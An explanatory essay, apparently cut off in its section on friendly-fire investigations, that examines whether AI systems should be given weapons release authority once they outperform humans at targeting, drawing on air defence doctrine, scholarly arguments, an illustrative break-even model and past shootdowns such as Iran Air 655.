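# Should AI systems be given weapons release authority once they outperform humans at targeting decisions?

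## How a decision to fire is made, and who may make it

Weapons release authority is the power to decide that a weapon may fire at a particular target. Traditionally, a human commander holds it, delegates some of it down the chain of command and answers for how subordinates use it. But machines already do much of the work that leads up to a shot, and some defensive systems can fire without waiting for a person's approval. As software gets better at recognising targets, governments must decide whether to give machines this authority more widely once they make better targeting decisions than people do.

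The mistake at issue is the wrongful engagement, an attack on a person or object that the attacker would not have attacked had they known the facts, such as a civilian or a friendly aircraft. An engagement is one use of a weapon against one target, from the decision to fire to the effect. Both people and machines commit wrongful engagements, and AI has already made targeting decisions in combat. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier. AI picked the targets, and the soldiers were probably the first people killed this way.

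### One engagement, from radar contact to result

The sequence behind a decision to fire is easiest to see in air defence, because machines already handle much of it. Suppose a missile battery is guarding an air base in wartime and something is flying towards it.

Detection comes first. A radar picks up an echo from an object, and the crew learns the object's range and bearing. Sensors and software do this nearly alone, and a person sees the result on a screen. Traditional early-warning systems have difficulty finding small, slow drones near the ground, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the air defence manual that the US services share.

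A computer uses repeated echoes to build a track, a running record of the object's position, height, speed and course. It shares the track with other units over data links. One track can represent a whole formation of aircraft. Crews may also apply one aircraft's label to others that fly in support of it, which is dangerous when a friendly fighter is chasing an enemy because both could be given the same label.

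The next step is to classify the object as a jet, helicopter, drone or ballistic missile. Most of the evidence comes from its speed, its flight path and the character of its radar return, and software can make the initial classification. The crew must then identify whose object it is, which is harder because an enemy and an ally may fly the same model of fighter. They use coded radio replies, the place where the flight began, emissions from the aircraft's own radar, reports from other units and sometimes visual sightings. An officer assigns the identity label, or a computer does so under criteria that commanders have set in advance.

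Once an aircraft has been labelled hostile, the person with authority to fire must decide whether to do so. The aircraft may be out of range, another target may be more urgent, or the rules in force may forbid the shot. That person also weighs the value of what the battery is defending, the danger to people underneath and the time left. If the decision is to fire, an operator or the fire-control computer releases the missile, and the system guides it. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a report to the US Congress on friendly fire, found that modern weapons almost always go where their users aim them. Friendly fire, an attack on one's own or allied forces in the belief that they are the enemy, overwhelmingly comes from aiming at the wrong target.

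Last, the crew uses radar to assess the result and decides whether to fire again. This assessment can show that the object came down, but it may take an investigation to establish what the object was.

### Friend, foe and silence

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio system that sends an aircraft a coded question and listens for a coded reply. Both need encryption, because an enemy who could forge the reply could fly through the defences as a friend, and one who could forge the question could trick friendly aircraft into revealing themselves.

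A correct reply is therefore good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but one that doesn't reply may be hostile, neutral, or a friend whose transponder has failed. For this reason the Office of Technology Assessment treated IFF as a way to identify friends only. Many small military drones carry no IFF, and some look just like the enemy's.

Defenders need other evidence to show that something is an enemy, and the make of the equipment is a less reliable sign than it was when NATO faced the Warsaw Pact. In the 1991 Gulf War, Syria fought on the American side with the same types of Soviet tanks that Iraq used, and Iraq flew the same type of French aircraft as France.

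When the evidence doesn't settle whether an aircraft is hostile, defenders rely on a presumption that varies from place to place. A US aircraft carrier is a single, enormously valuable target, so in wartime its defenders presume that an approaching aircraft is hostile until proven otherwise. Fighter pilots defending a wide area with several layers of defence behind them presume that an aircraft is not hostile until proven otherwise, because an enemy they miss will meet another defender further on.

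A little arithmetic makes the logic exact. Let *p* be the probability that the contact is hostile, *F* the harm of shooting a friend or neutral, and *L* the harm of letting an enemy through. Firing does less expected harm than holding fire when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is to say when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*).

If the two harms are equal, the defender should fire at anything more than 50 percent likely to be hostile. That threshold falls to 10 percent if missing an enemy would be nine times as bad as killing a friend, and rises to 90 percent if killing a friend would be nine times as bad. Better recognition, by a person or a machine, improves the estimate of *p*. The sizes of the two harms are judgements about what a ship or an aircraft full of people is worth, which sensors can't measure.

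People under threat also lower their threshold for judging a target hostile, without meaning to. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that gunners in training who had just come under attack from "hostile" aircraft were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile.

### Who holds the authority

US air defence doctrine divides the power to act into parts. Its holders may label a contact under identification authority, prepare to engage it under commit authority, for instance by sending a fighter to intercept or telling a battery to track, and permit the shot under engagement authority. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use "weapons release authority" only for the authority, originating with the President, to use the interceptors that protect the US homeland from ballistic missiles. In the wider debate, the phrase roughly means engagement authority over any weapon.

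Engagement authority starts with the commander of the joint force, who normally delegates it to an area air defence commander, who may pass it on to regional and sector commanders. A commander may delegate the power to commit but keep the power to engage, so that a junior unit does not widen a war by accident. Headquarters normally monitors its units and intervenes only when needed, for example to stop them from firing on friendly aircraft. Under the manual, whoever receives identification authority must be able to do the job in real time, a condition that is relevant to machines too. The Joint Chiefs reissued the manual in April 2023. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* notes a one-word change in its definition of combat identification, the process of characterising a contact well enough to support a decision to fire.

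The holder of this authority must follow rules of engagement, which are orders that set out when, and within what limits, forces may start or continue fighting. They combine law, policy and military aims. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a US Army handbook for military lawyers, describes two grounds for opening fire. If the proper authority has declared a force hostile, troops may attack its members because they belong to it, unless they are surrendering or are too wounded or sick to fight. Otherwise, troops must see a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, which means a threat of imminent, though not necessarily immediate, force. Commanders always keep the right and obligation to defend their units.

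To attack a declared enemy, a machine mainly has to recognize the target, although someone still has to notice if the enemy surrenders. Judging hostile intent also requires working out what another person is about to do.

Rules may also demand positive identification, which is based on physical evidence such as a sighting, an IFF reply or a known point of departure. The fallback is procedural identification, which counts an aircraft as friendly if it keeps to the agreed route, height and time. An aircraft that doesn't may count as hostile if nothing else identifies it, though it could as easily be a lost pilot as an attacker. Commanders can loosen or tighten these identification requirements by setting a "weapons control status". Under "free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly; under "tight", only at what they have identified as hostile; under "hold", only in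 self-defence or on a direct order. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that during a mass attack, perhaps with nuclear or chemical warheads, a commander may have to rely on weaker identification and run a higher risk of friendly fire so that nothing gets through.

The law of war limits how far such trading can go. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. The U.S. Air Force's *Law of War (LoW) Advanced* (2018), a training course, teaches that this limit applies even where the attacker is justified in acting. Distinction depends heavily on identifying the target, while proportionality is judged afterwards, when deciding whether to fire. A crew that has correctly identified a drone overhead as hostile may still have to consider where the wreckage will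 land.

*Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) observes that when lawyers discuss in the abstract how sure an attacker must be, they have tended to imagine a fixed threshold of certainty. Judging by the carrier and area defence cases, commanders in practice use a threshold that varies with the situation.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three common phrases describe a person's role in the decision to fire. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon proceeds unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, no one approves or stops the attack. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. The Pentagon's definition, in its directive on autonomy in weapons, expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so a weapon with a human on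 the loop still counts as autonomous.

The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) treats the difference between having a human "on" the loop and "out of" the loop as one of degree. Its example is a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a set area. The commander nominally supervises the gun and can switch it off, but it may act too fast for the commander to stop it.

Some air defence systems now in service, including Patriot missile batteries and warships with the Aegis combat system, can identify contacts automatically. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that this can reduce the crew's workload and speed up identification in crowded, fast-moving skies, but can also lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians or unintended protection for an enemy. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two former Pentagon advisers on such weapons, point out in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition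 Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026) that since the 1980s, Patriot and the Navy's close-in guns have been able to detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human could. Once a crew selects an automatic mode, the commander still formally holds the authority to fire, but the machine applies it to each contact.

In a drone strike on a ground target, software may recommend targets, but people usually decide whether to proceed and pass the approved targets to the weapon operators. The Bakhmut swarm was an exception.

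How much a machine decides depends on the targets, area and time it is given, as well as on whether a person approves each shot. Under the Pentagon's definition, a ship's gun that fires only at fast objects approaching the hull during a missile attack is an autonomous weapon. So is a drone ordered to find soldiers anywhere in a district over an afternoon, though it has far more to decide.

That breadth is one reason the definition remains in dispute. According to Lundgren and Wood's *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), this "standard" view covers landmines and decades-old missile interceptors. A rival "demanding" view reserves the term for machines with something closer to agency. Britain's definition once required a capacity to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed Britain to say that it had no such weapons. In September 2026 a United Nations expert group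 agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons close to the Pentagon's. The legal scholar Aurel Sari objects, in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), that this description could cover a distant sensor just because it might feed data to a weapon, since the description depends on what a combination of components is capable of.

### What "outperform" could mean

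A claim that machines outperform people at targeting can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may be nearly worthless for another.

Outperforming humans may mean that the machine recognises objects better, labelling more of them correctly when shown the same images or radar tracks. This is the easiest of the three meanings to test, but recognition is only part of the problem. The Office of Technology Assessment reproduced a US Army breakdown of 58 friendly-fire incidents with directly aimed weapons in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam. It attributed 26 percent to misidentification of the target and 45 percent to failures of coordination, such as units not knowing where their neighbours were.

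A stronger claim is that the machine makes the whole decision to fire better, including whether to wait. In many of the friendly-fire attacks of the Gulf War, a crew fired quickly although nothing was threatening it and it could have taken longer. Better target identification would have helped, but so would more patience, even without better identification. Testing this claim requires a standard for making the right decision as well as for identifying the target correctly, and two competent commanders may disagree about the right decision.

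The broadest claim of better performance is that fewer civilians and friendly troops would die over a whole campaign for the same military result. Caution in a single engagement can work against this. The Office of Technology Assessment drew total losses as a U-shaped curve, in which stricter precautions at first reduce losses by preventing friendly fire, then increase them because more of the enemy survive to shoot back. How serious friendly fire appears also depends on the comparison. In the Gulf War it killed 35 Americans, which was 24 percent of American combat deaths but well under 1 percent of the number of enemy dead, which was 20,000 or more.

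The number of wrongful engagements also depends on how many engagements are fought. If a machine makes half as many errors per engagement as the people it replaced, but its speed and low cost lead its owners to fight three times as many engagements, wrongful engagements will rise by 50 percent.

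## The argument that machines would make fewer mistakes

People hold weapons release authority now, and some of them are exhausted or afraid when they use it. Some kill the wrong people as a result. If a machine in their place would kill fewer, the argument runs, the machine should decide. Written out in full, this takes five premises:

1. People who decide when to fire commit wrongful engagements, partly because they are tired, frightened or angry.
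2. In at least some kinds of combat, a machine would commit fewer wrongful engagements than people would, including people who have a machine advising them.
3. Handing over the decision would lower the total harm from wrongful engagements, and not only the harm per engagement.
4. Governments should choose whichever decision-maker does the least harm to people whom nobody meant to attack.
5. Nothing else about letting a machine decide to kill is wrong enough to outweigh that reduction in harm.

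If all five premises hold, governments should give machines the authority in those kinds of combat. The first three are factual, and evidence could disprove any of them. The fourth and fifth are moral. Short versions of the argument leave out the option of a person advised by a machine and the difference between total harm and harm per engagement, but the conclusion doesn't follow without them.

In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), the legal scholar Yuval Shany opposes autonomous weapons even if they outperform people at following the rules of war. Other critics have conceded more. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, quotes two of them in his defence of such weapons, *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). The philosopher Robert Sparrow accepted that if machines killed fewer noncombatants than human troops, there would be "a strong consequentialist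 case" for using them, meaning a case based on results. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, wrote in 2013 that if machines could comply with the law better than people, there might even be an obligation to use them. But Heyns also argued that a person should decide afresh each time whether to use force, even if a machine would be more accurate.

### Fear, anger and self-preservation

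The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the most prominent version of the argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He expected robots to behave better in battle than soldiers do, though not perfectly, and he gave six reasons. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when its target is uncertain. Its designers can leave out fear and anger. It need not be prone to "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe, which may have contributed to the US Navy's destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988. It can carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that works through walls. It can combine information from more sources in less time. A robot working alongside soldiers can also record and report their violations.

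The argument about self-preservation holds up when the harms of firing and waiting are compared, because the less harm a missed enemy would do, the surer the shooter must be before firing. A soldier who may die if he waits risks his own life by waiting and an innocent person's by firing. If the two deaths count equally, he needs to be at least 50 percent sure that the target is an enemy. If only a robot is at risk, and its loss counts for a ninth as much as a death, the threshold rises to 90 percent and the robot can wait. But this applies only when the machine has nothing except itself to protect. When a missile battery guards a crowded air base, missing an enemy does just as much harm whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

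The advantage also doesn't depend on letting the machine decide, since a drone pilot thousands of miles away isn't in danger either. Better sensors, faster processing of reports and a robot that records soldiers' crimes could likewise help a commander who keeps the authority to fire. They are reasons to hand over that authority only when a person would have too little time to use the information. Arkin's remaining reasons, the absence of emotion and of scenario fulfillment, are more relevant to who should decide.

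Arkin relied heavily on a 2006 report about troops in Iraq, from the US Surgeon General's office, for his evidence about soldiers. About 10 percent of the soldiers and marines said they had mistreated noncombatants by needlessly damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone. Seventeen percent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreatment as those with low levels.

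These disturbing answers mostly concern cruelty, such as kicking a civilian, which is usually deliberate, so they provide little evidence of how often troops attack someone by mistake. A machine without anger might prevent some of the cruelty. It might also carry out a cruel order more reliably than a soldier would, unless its designers enabled it to refuse, and Arkin acknowledges that armed forces may be reluctant to allow that.

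In 2010 Arkin listed "daunting problems" that remained, including translating the law of war into a form that a machine could use, telling combatants from noncombatants better than people can, and making clear who would be responsible for what the machine did. Three years later, his *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* described a prototype that his laboratory had tested only in simulation. He thought that robots could eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers, "but not soon and not easily", and that there might then be a moral imperative to use them. He compared this to the imperative that Human Rights Watch saw in using precision-guided weapons in cities. He supported a moratorium in the meantime.

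Arkin argued for using autonomous weapons in narrow roles, not for a general transfer of authority to machines. In a later magazine piece, he called the current level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable" but proposed autonomous weapons only for specialised missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a demilitarised zone, and for high-intensity war between states.

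### From better results to a duty

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that armed forces would be obliged to use autonomous systems if these proved better than people at attacking moving or unexpected targets. She called this "a very high bar". The machine would have to be better at identifying the target, responding to events and respecting the rules of engagement. Manufacturers and the armed forces would have to prove that it was, and certify such weapons before use. She also wanted the United States to stop indemnifying weapons makers against battlefield accidents.

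Cummings thought that machines already outperformed humans against fixed, well-mapped targets. A Tomahawk cruise missile can hit a building from more than 1,000 miles away with an accuracy of metres, while a pilot on the same mission may be tired, overloaded and under fire. But people choose the building, so although the Tomahawk's record is good evidence that machines can deliver a weapon better than a pilot, it only weakly supports the claim that they can decide what to attack.

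One of her own examples is the 1999 US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three journalists. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the reviewers didn't catch the error. With those coordinates, a calmer pilot or a more accurate bomb would not have prevented the strike on the embassy.

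Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of civilians, requires attackers to take "all feasible precautions" when they choose their weapons and methods. In a 2018 report for CNA, a non-profit research organisation that advises the US government, Larry Lewis argued that choosing an autonomous weapon might count as such a precaution, and so be compulsory in some circumstances, if a state had measured its wrongful engagements and found a lower rate for autonomous weapons than for others. Heller argues more confidently that the article would require a state to use an autonomous weapon if doing so would reduce civilian casualties.

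Both versions of the argument depend on comparing weapons that the state could use for the attack in question. A lower error rate over open water wouldn't oblige anyone to use the machine in a city. Lewis proposed starting with easier settings, such as air defence and underwater warfare, and learning from them before attempting harder ones, though he warned that air defence still carries a risk of friendly fire.

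Lewis also wanted to persuade diplomats that having a human pull the trigger does not solve the problem. He pointed out that misidentification by people lay behind about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. Joshua Keating (2026) similarly argues in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that the dangers of AI-enabled weapons remain when a human is in the loop. This weakens the case for relying on human approval, but it doesn't show that removing the human would help. Lewis preferred to move human judgement earlier, into planning and the study of normal civilian life in an area, so that troops had fewer decisions to make under pressure.

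The argument can be made within just war theory, which does not decide what is right by adding up harms across people. Simpson and Müller (2015) defend autonomous weapons this way in *Just War and Robots' Killings*. As Lewis summarises their view, states must make the risk from such weapons as low as feasible, and there is no moral dilemma if noncombatants then face less risk than they would from human soldiers. David Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, argues from the military side that well-designed and properly controlled weapons would make the use of force more ethical, and that a ban would be counterproductive. Wood (2025) sees today's autonomous weapons as a further step towards less brutal war, despite "very real limitations".

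### Better than whom, and where

In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), a reply to critics, Heller argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only if the weapon can comply with the law of war at least as well as human soldiers could there. The state always bears the burden of showing this, he argues. He expects that machines may meet this standard before long in the air and at sea, but perhaps not for decades, and possibly never, in close fighting in dense cities. He says he will join the campaign to ban autonomous weapons if they can't do better than soldiers.

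Heller is optimistic partly because he thinks much of the law of war depends on things an attacker can see, such as a uniform, a white flag or raised hands, rather than on what people are thinking. He accepts that some decisions need human judgement, such as whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting. He also thinks that armed forces can train machines for more situations than they can train soldiers for, and more realistically, because no exercise can give a soldier a real fear of death. Critics reply that test results may not carry over to a new battlefield. Heller answers that soldiers' training has the same weakness.

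Heller's most distinctive argument is that a machine applies rules people set before the battle, when they have slept and have time to consult others. A soldier, or a supervisor watching the machine's screen, has to choose during the fight. Heller therefore expects the people who program and activate a weapon to make better decisions than those who try to control it in real time. He also expects some supervisors to trust a reliable machine too readily. This is a serious reply to those who would keep a human in the loop, but people who decide early can't know what the situation will look like later. They can also make mistakes when they have plenty of time, as the planners who chose the target in Belgrade did.

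*Beyond the Ban* (Trabucco and Heller, 2022) proposes six steps for meeting the burden of proof on each rule of war. Researchers would identify the mental tasks that the rule requires, measure how well machines and soldiers perform them now, estimate how far each could improve, and map the situations in which one does better than the other. For example, an attacker might come across a parked civilian truck full of building supplies in an area where enemy forces are operating. To spare it, the attacker must recognise a vehicle, tell it from a tank, see that it is civilian and work out that its cargo isn't ammunition. A machine might be excellent at telling trucks from tanks but very bad at judging what a truck is carrying.

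Trabucco and Heller wrote that no one had yet made a systematic comparison of this kind. Heller's rule puts the burden of proof on the state, so people keep weapons release authority when the evidence is missing.

### A wrong call in Khowst

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) describes his own targeting mistake. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. The Rangers had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet and taken several casualties. Smoke from a burning ammunition cache was drifting up the ridge. Intercepted radio messages indicated the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers, using powerful scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it.

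Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit fellow Rangers. A bullet wounded one, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

In his account, Ramos emphasises that all his information pointed in the same direction and that he trusted his men, rather than that he was exhausted. A rested officer with the same reports might well have fired, and so might a machine that received only those reports. A machine with its own sensors might have detected a contradiction, and Ramos also thinks that a system that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

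He still wants machines to inform the decision, not make it. He says autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, but close ground combat requires judgement that AI can't supply. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context and behaviour to tell which.

His story supports the first half of this position better than the second. It shows how machine advice could have helped, but it also shows an experienced officer with excellent support using his judgement and getting it wrong. One case can't establish whether a human or a machine would err less often. Supporters of autonomy need to show that a machine would do better than Ramos with a machine warning him that the reports conflict, not only better than Ramos as he was in 2009.

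Although Ramos and Heller reach different conclusions, both think autonomy is most promising in the air and at sea and least promising in close ground combat. Heller leaves open whether machines will ever be good enough for the hardest settings, while Ramos thinks the obstacle there is permanent.

### How much worse could a machine be and still win?

A simple model shows how the argument depends on why people make mistakes. It is only illustrative, and its numbers are assumptions. Divide people's wrongful engagements into three shares that add up to 1:

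- *f* is the share due to fatigue and fear.
- *m* is the share due to misidentification.
- *c* is the share due to earlier failures, such as the bad intelligence that led to the embassy bombing.

Suppose that a machine removes *f* entirely, leaves *c* as it was and misidentifies targets *r* times as often as people do. For every wrongful engagement that people would have committed, the machine commits

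*c* + *m* × *r*.

The machine does better if this comes to less than 1. Because the three shares add up to 1, that happens when

*r* < 1 + *f* / *m*.

Suppose fatigue and fear cause 15 percent of people's wrongful engagements, misidentification causes 50 percent, and other factors cause the remaining 35 percent. A machine that never gets tired or frightened could misidentify targets almost 30 percent more often than people (0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3) and still commit fewer wrongful engagements overall. That is the most favourable way to state the argument. But a machine that is only as good as people at identification would remove just 15 percent of wrongful engagements, and even perfect identification would leave 35 percent.

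The result changes if autonomy also leads to more fighting. If the number of engagements doubles, the machine's rate of wrongful engagements must be less than half the human rate to reduce the total. That requires *c* + *m* × *r* to be below 0.5, so *r* must be below 0.3.

| Machine's misidentifications compared with people's (*r*) | Wrongful engagements, same number of engagements (people = 1) | Wrongful engagements, twice as many engagements (people = 1) |
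|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.70 |
| 1.3 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

A machine that halves misidentification still increases the total by 20 percent if its owners use it twice as often. If they use it about three times as often, even a machine that never misidentifies a target increases the total, because the earlier failures multiply too. Extra fighting is a real possibility. Heller himself thinks weapons that spare both soldiers and foreign civilians could make democracies more willing to go to war.

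These limits depend on the shares used. In the US Army's breakdown of past friendly-fire incidents, *m* is 0.26 and *c*, the share from coordination failures, is 0.45. If we assume, generously, that fatigue and fear caused all the rest, and that every coordination failure would still happen with machines, a machine could misidentify targets about 2.1 times as often as people and break even. With twice as many engagements, though, that ratio, *r*, would have to be below about 0.2.

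Two of the model's assumptions could be wrong in opposite directions. A machine with access to more sources might catch some bad intelligence, which would reduce *c*. It might also make mistakes that people never make, for instance when an enemy deceives its sensors, and the model includes no separate share for these mistakes.

The main flaw is that the shares overlap, because fatigue and fear also cause misidentification. Heller collects experiments in which anxious or mentally exhausted people shot at the wrong targets more often. When a tired gunner mistakes a friendly truck for an enemy one, an investigator could reasonably put the error under either *f* or *m*.

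The choice affects the limit a great deal. Suppose that 0.2 of the 0.5 in *m* consists of misidentifications that rested, calm people would have avoided. Moving them to *f* makes *f* 0.35 and *m* 0.3, and the limit rises from 1.3 to about 2.2. The machine is the same, but *r* now compares it with rested people instead of people in combat.

The limit of 2.2 applies when the machine is compared with rested volunteers, and the limit of 1.3 when it is compared with tired soldiers in the field. Using the wrong limit can mislead the tester. A machine that misidentified targets twice as often as rested volunteers in a laboratory test would fail the limit of 1.3, yet in combat it would commit 0.35 + 0.3 × 2, or 0.95, wrongful engagements for each one by people, which is slightly fewer. If a machine misidentified targets twice as often as tired soldiers in the field, it would pass the limit of 2.2,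 but it would commit 0.35 + 0.5 × 2, or 1.35, wrongful engagements for each one by people, and more people would die by mistake.

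## Investigations of aircraft shot down by mistake

How much a machine could improve on people depends on why people shoot at the wrong aircraft. The Office of Technology Assessment noted in 1993 that many people attribute friendly fire mainly or entirely to misidentification. If misidentification were the only cause, better recognition software would prevent most of these shootdowns. Official investigations are good evidence of the causes because investigators can replay recordings, question the crews and establish what the target was.

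### Two hundred causes in ten incidents

In 2006, British defence researchers counted the factors that contributed to ten friendly fire incidents from the 1991 Gulf War, the 1994 humanitarian operation in northern Iraq and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They built a timeline of each incident from official inquiries, listed every factor, however minor, and put each into one of twelve categories.

| Category | Factors | Examples of what the researchers filed there |
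|---|---|---|
| Communications and information | 42 | Radio failures, unreliable or unshared information |
| Command and control | 27 | Orders, briefing, planning, coordination |
| Procedures | 27 | Rules of engagement, fire discipline, navigation |
| Misidentification | 25 | The target's appearance or actions, recognition training, restricted vision |
| Cognitive factors | 22 | Expectation, attention, workload, judgement of risk |
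| Teamwork | 15 | Leadership, unclear roles |
| Preparation before deployment | 14 | Training, rehearsals |
| Situational awareness | 10 | A person's or team's grasp of who is where |
| Physical or physiological | 9 | Fatigue, stress, anxiety, confusion, fear |
| Equipment and technology | 5 | Breakdowns, too much trust in technology |
| Environment | 3 | Weather, terrain, time of day |
| Platform configuration | 1 | Layout of the vehicle or aircraft |

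Misidentification makes up 25 of the 200 factors, or 12.5 percent. The category that includes fatigue, fear, stress, anxiety and confusion makes up 4.5 percent, which is weak evidence that exhausted, frightened people are the main problem. Some effects of fatigue and fear may have been counted as cognitive factors, since laboratory experiments link stress to poorer judgement. But even if every cognitive factor came from stress or tiredness, the two categories together would make up only 15.5 percent.

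These percentages are shares of factors, not of incidents, so they can't be used as *f* and *m* in the break-even formula. The average incident had 20 factors. The nine physical and physiological ones could all come from two or three incidents or be spread over nearly all ten, and every factor counts equally, whether it is a missing map or an exhausted gunner. The researchers warned that they had sorted the factors by their own judgement, that ten incidents are few, and that their scheme understated poor situational awareness because they had often put its causes in other categories. Months after an incident, an inquiry can also document a broken radio more easily than how frightened someone was.

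The ten incidents also include both land and air cases. In one British case from 2003, a tank crew near Basra fired on another British tank and killed two soldiers. The crew had not completed the drill for identifying a target. But planners had also missed a dam that appeared on one series of maps but not another, and nobody had properly briefed the troops on changes to the boundaries between units. If the crew had plotted the target accurately, they would have seen that it was on the friendly side of a canal. Air defenders can't use a landmark like this, but they do have identification friend or foe (IFF) systems, so their mistakes may have a different mix of causes.

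### The last link in the chain

The Office of Technology Assessment had reached a similar view from older wars, finding that a friendly fire attack is usually the last in a chain of mistakes. It found that poor navigation, communication, planning and fire discipline, and occasionally faulty equipment, are responsible at least as often as misidentification. In the US Army's breakdown of 58 incidents, 19 percent were due to inexperience, 10 percent to unknown factors, and the rest to misidentification or coordination problems. The breakdown has no category for fatigue or fear, although either could account for some of the unknown share.

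Navigation errors, like fatigue, are hard to separate from misidentification. The Office pointed out that a gunner may aim at a friendly vehicle because he is lost, but won't fire unless he also fails to recognise it.

Definitions make the problem worse. Researchers from Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia agreed, for their joint work, to define friendly fire as a deliberate attack on something that isn't the enemy in the belief that it is. Every friendly fire attack under that definition involves a misidentification, so the claim that most mistaken engagements in the air are misidentifications is close to a tautology. Misidentification is the final error, the false belief on which the shooter acted. The underlying cause is whatever produced that belief or let someone act on it unchecked.

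On July 11, 1943, 144 American transport planes carried paratroopers to a beachhead in Sicily. Commanders had told the fleet and the troops to expect them, but German bombers had attacked a few hours earlier. When a single machine-gunner opened fire, gunners on shore and on ships joined in. They shot down 23 planes, damaged 37 and killed 141 people. The Office attributed this mainly to poor fire discipline, and fear probably contributed. An automated gun that did not respond to nearby gunfire might have held its fire, but a network of machines that shared one label wrongly marking the planes as hostile could have fired together even faster.

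During the Battle of Britain, Canadian fighter pilots mistook British Blenheims for German Junkers bombers, which looked similar. The first group recognised the mistake at the last second and broke off. The next group had already decided that the planes were German, so they took the Blenheims' recognition flares for tracer fire, which was partly why they attacked. A machine reading a coded signal would be unlikely to make that particular mistake.

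Finding where the information went wrong helps in judging whether a machine would have avoided a shootdown. If the console showed the right data and a person misread it, software reading the same data would probably have done better. Software would repeat the mistake if the data were already wrong when they reached the console. If someone else in the force had correctly identified the aircraft, the outcome would depend on whether that person could communicate with the shooter, human or machine.

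### Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian Airbus over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter diving to attack them. It didn't answer their radio warnings, and Captain Will Rogers had only a few minutes to decide whether to fire.

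Navy investigators found from the ship's recorded data that the Aegis combat system had correctly tracked the aircraft climbing through about 12,000 feet at around 380 knots. Crew members had reported it descending and speeding up, and one reported altitude was as low as 7,800 feet. An operator had also reported a radio code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, but the airliner was sending a code that civil aircraft use. The investigators thought the operator had probably left his equipment pointed at the airfield and picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

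The investigators concluded that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. Arkin's phrase "scenario fulfillment" comes from this case, which supports his argument more than the other five shootdowns considered here because software would not have misread a recorded climb as a dive.

It is less certain that software would have held fire. The aircraft had left a partly military airfield, was flying towards a ship in combat and had ignored warnings. Its civil code was weak evidence that it was a civilian aircraft, since military aircraft can send one too. If its designers had set a low threshold for firing to protect the ship, a machine might have fired even if it had read every number correctly.

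The facts also support a smaller remedy, a better display. The ship's large displays didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings on a small screen during a battle. An arrow showing climb or descent could have revealed their mistake and left the decision with the captain. Another captain, commanding the nearby American frigate USS Sides, followed the same track and judged that the aircraft was no threat to his ship.

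### The Black Hawks over Iraq

Fear had much less to do with the shootdown of two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq on April 14, 1994. The helicopters were carrying officials from the operation that protected the Kurds. Two American F-15 fighters patrolling the no-fly zone picked them up on radar as low, slow aircraft. The fighter pilots mistook them for Iraqi Hinds, a Soviet-made attack helicopter, and shot both down, killing 26 people. The British researchers drew on this operation for their count, so this shootdown is very probably one of their ten.

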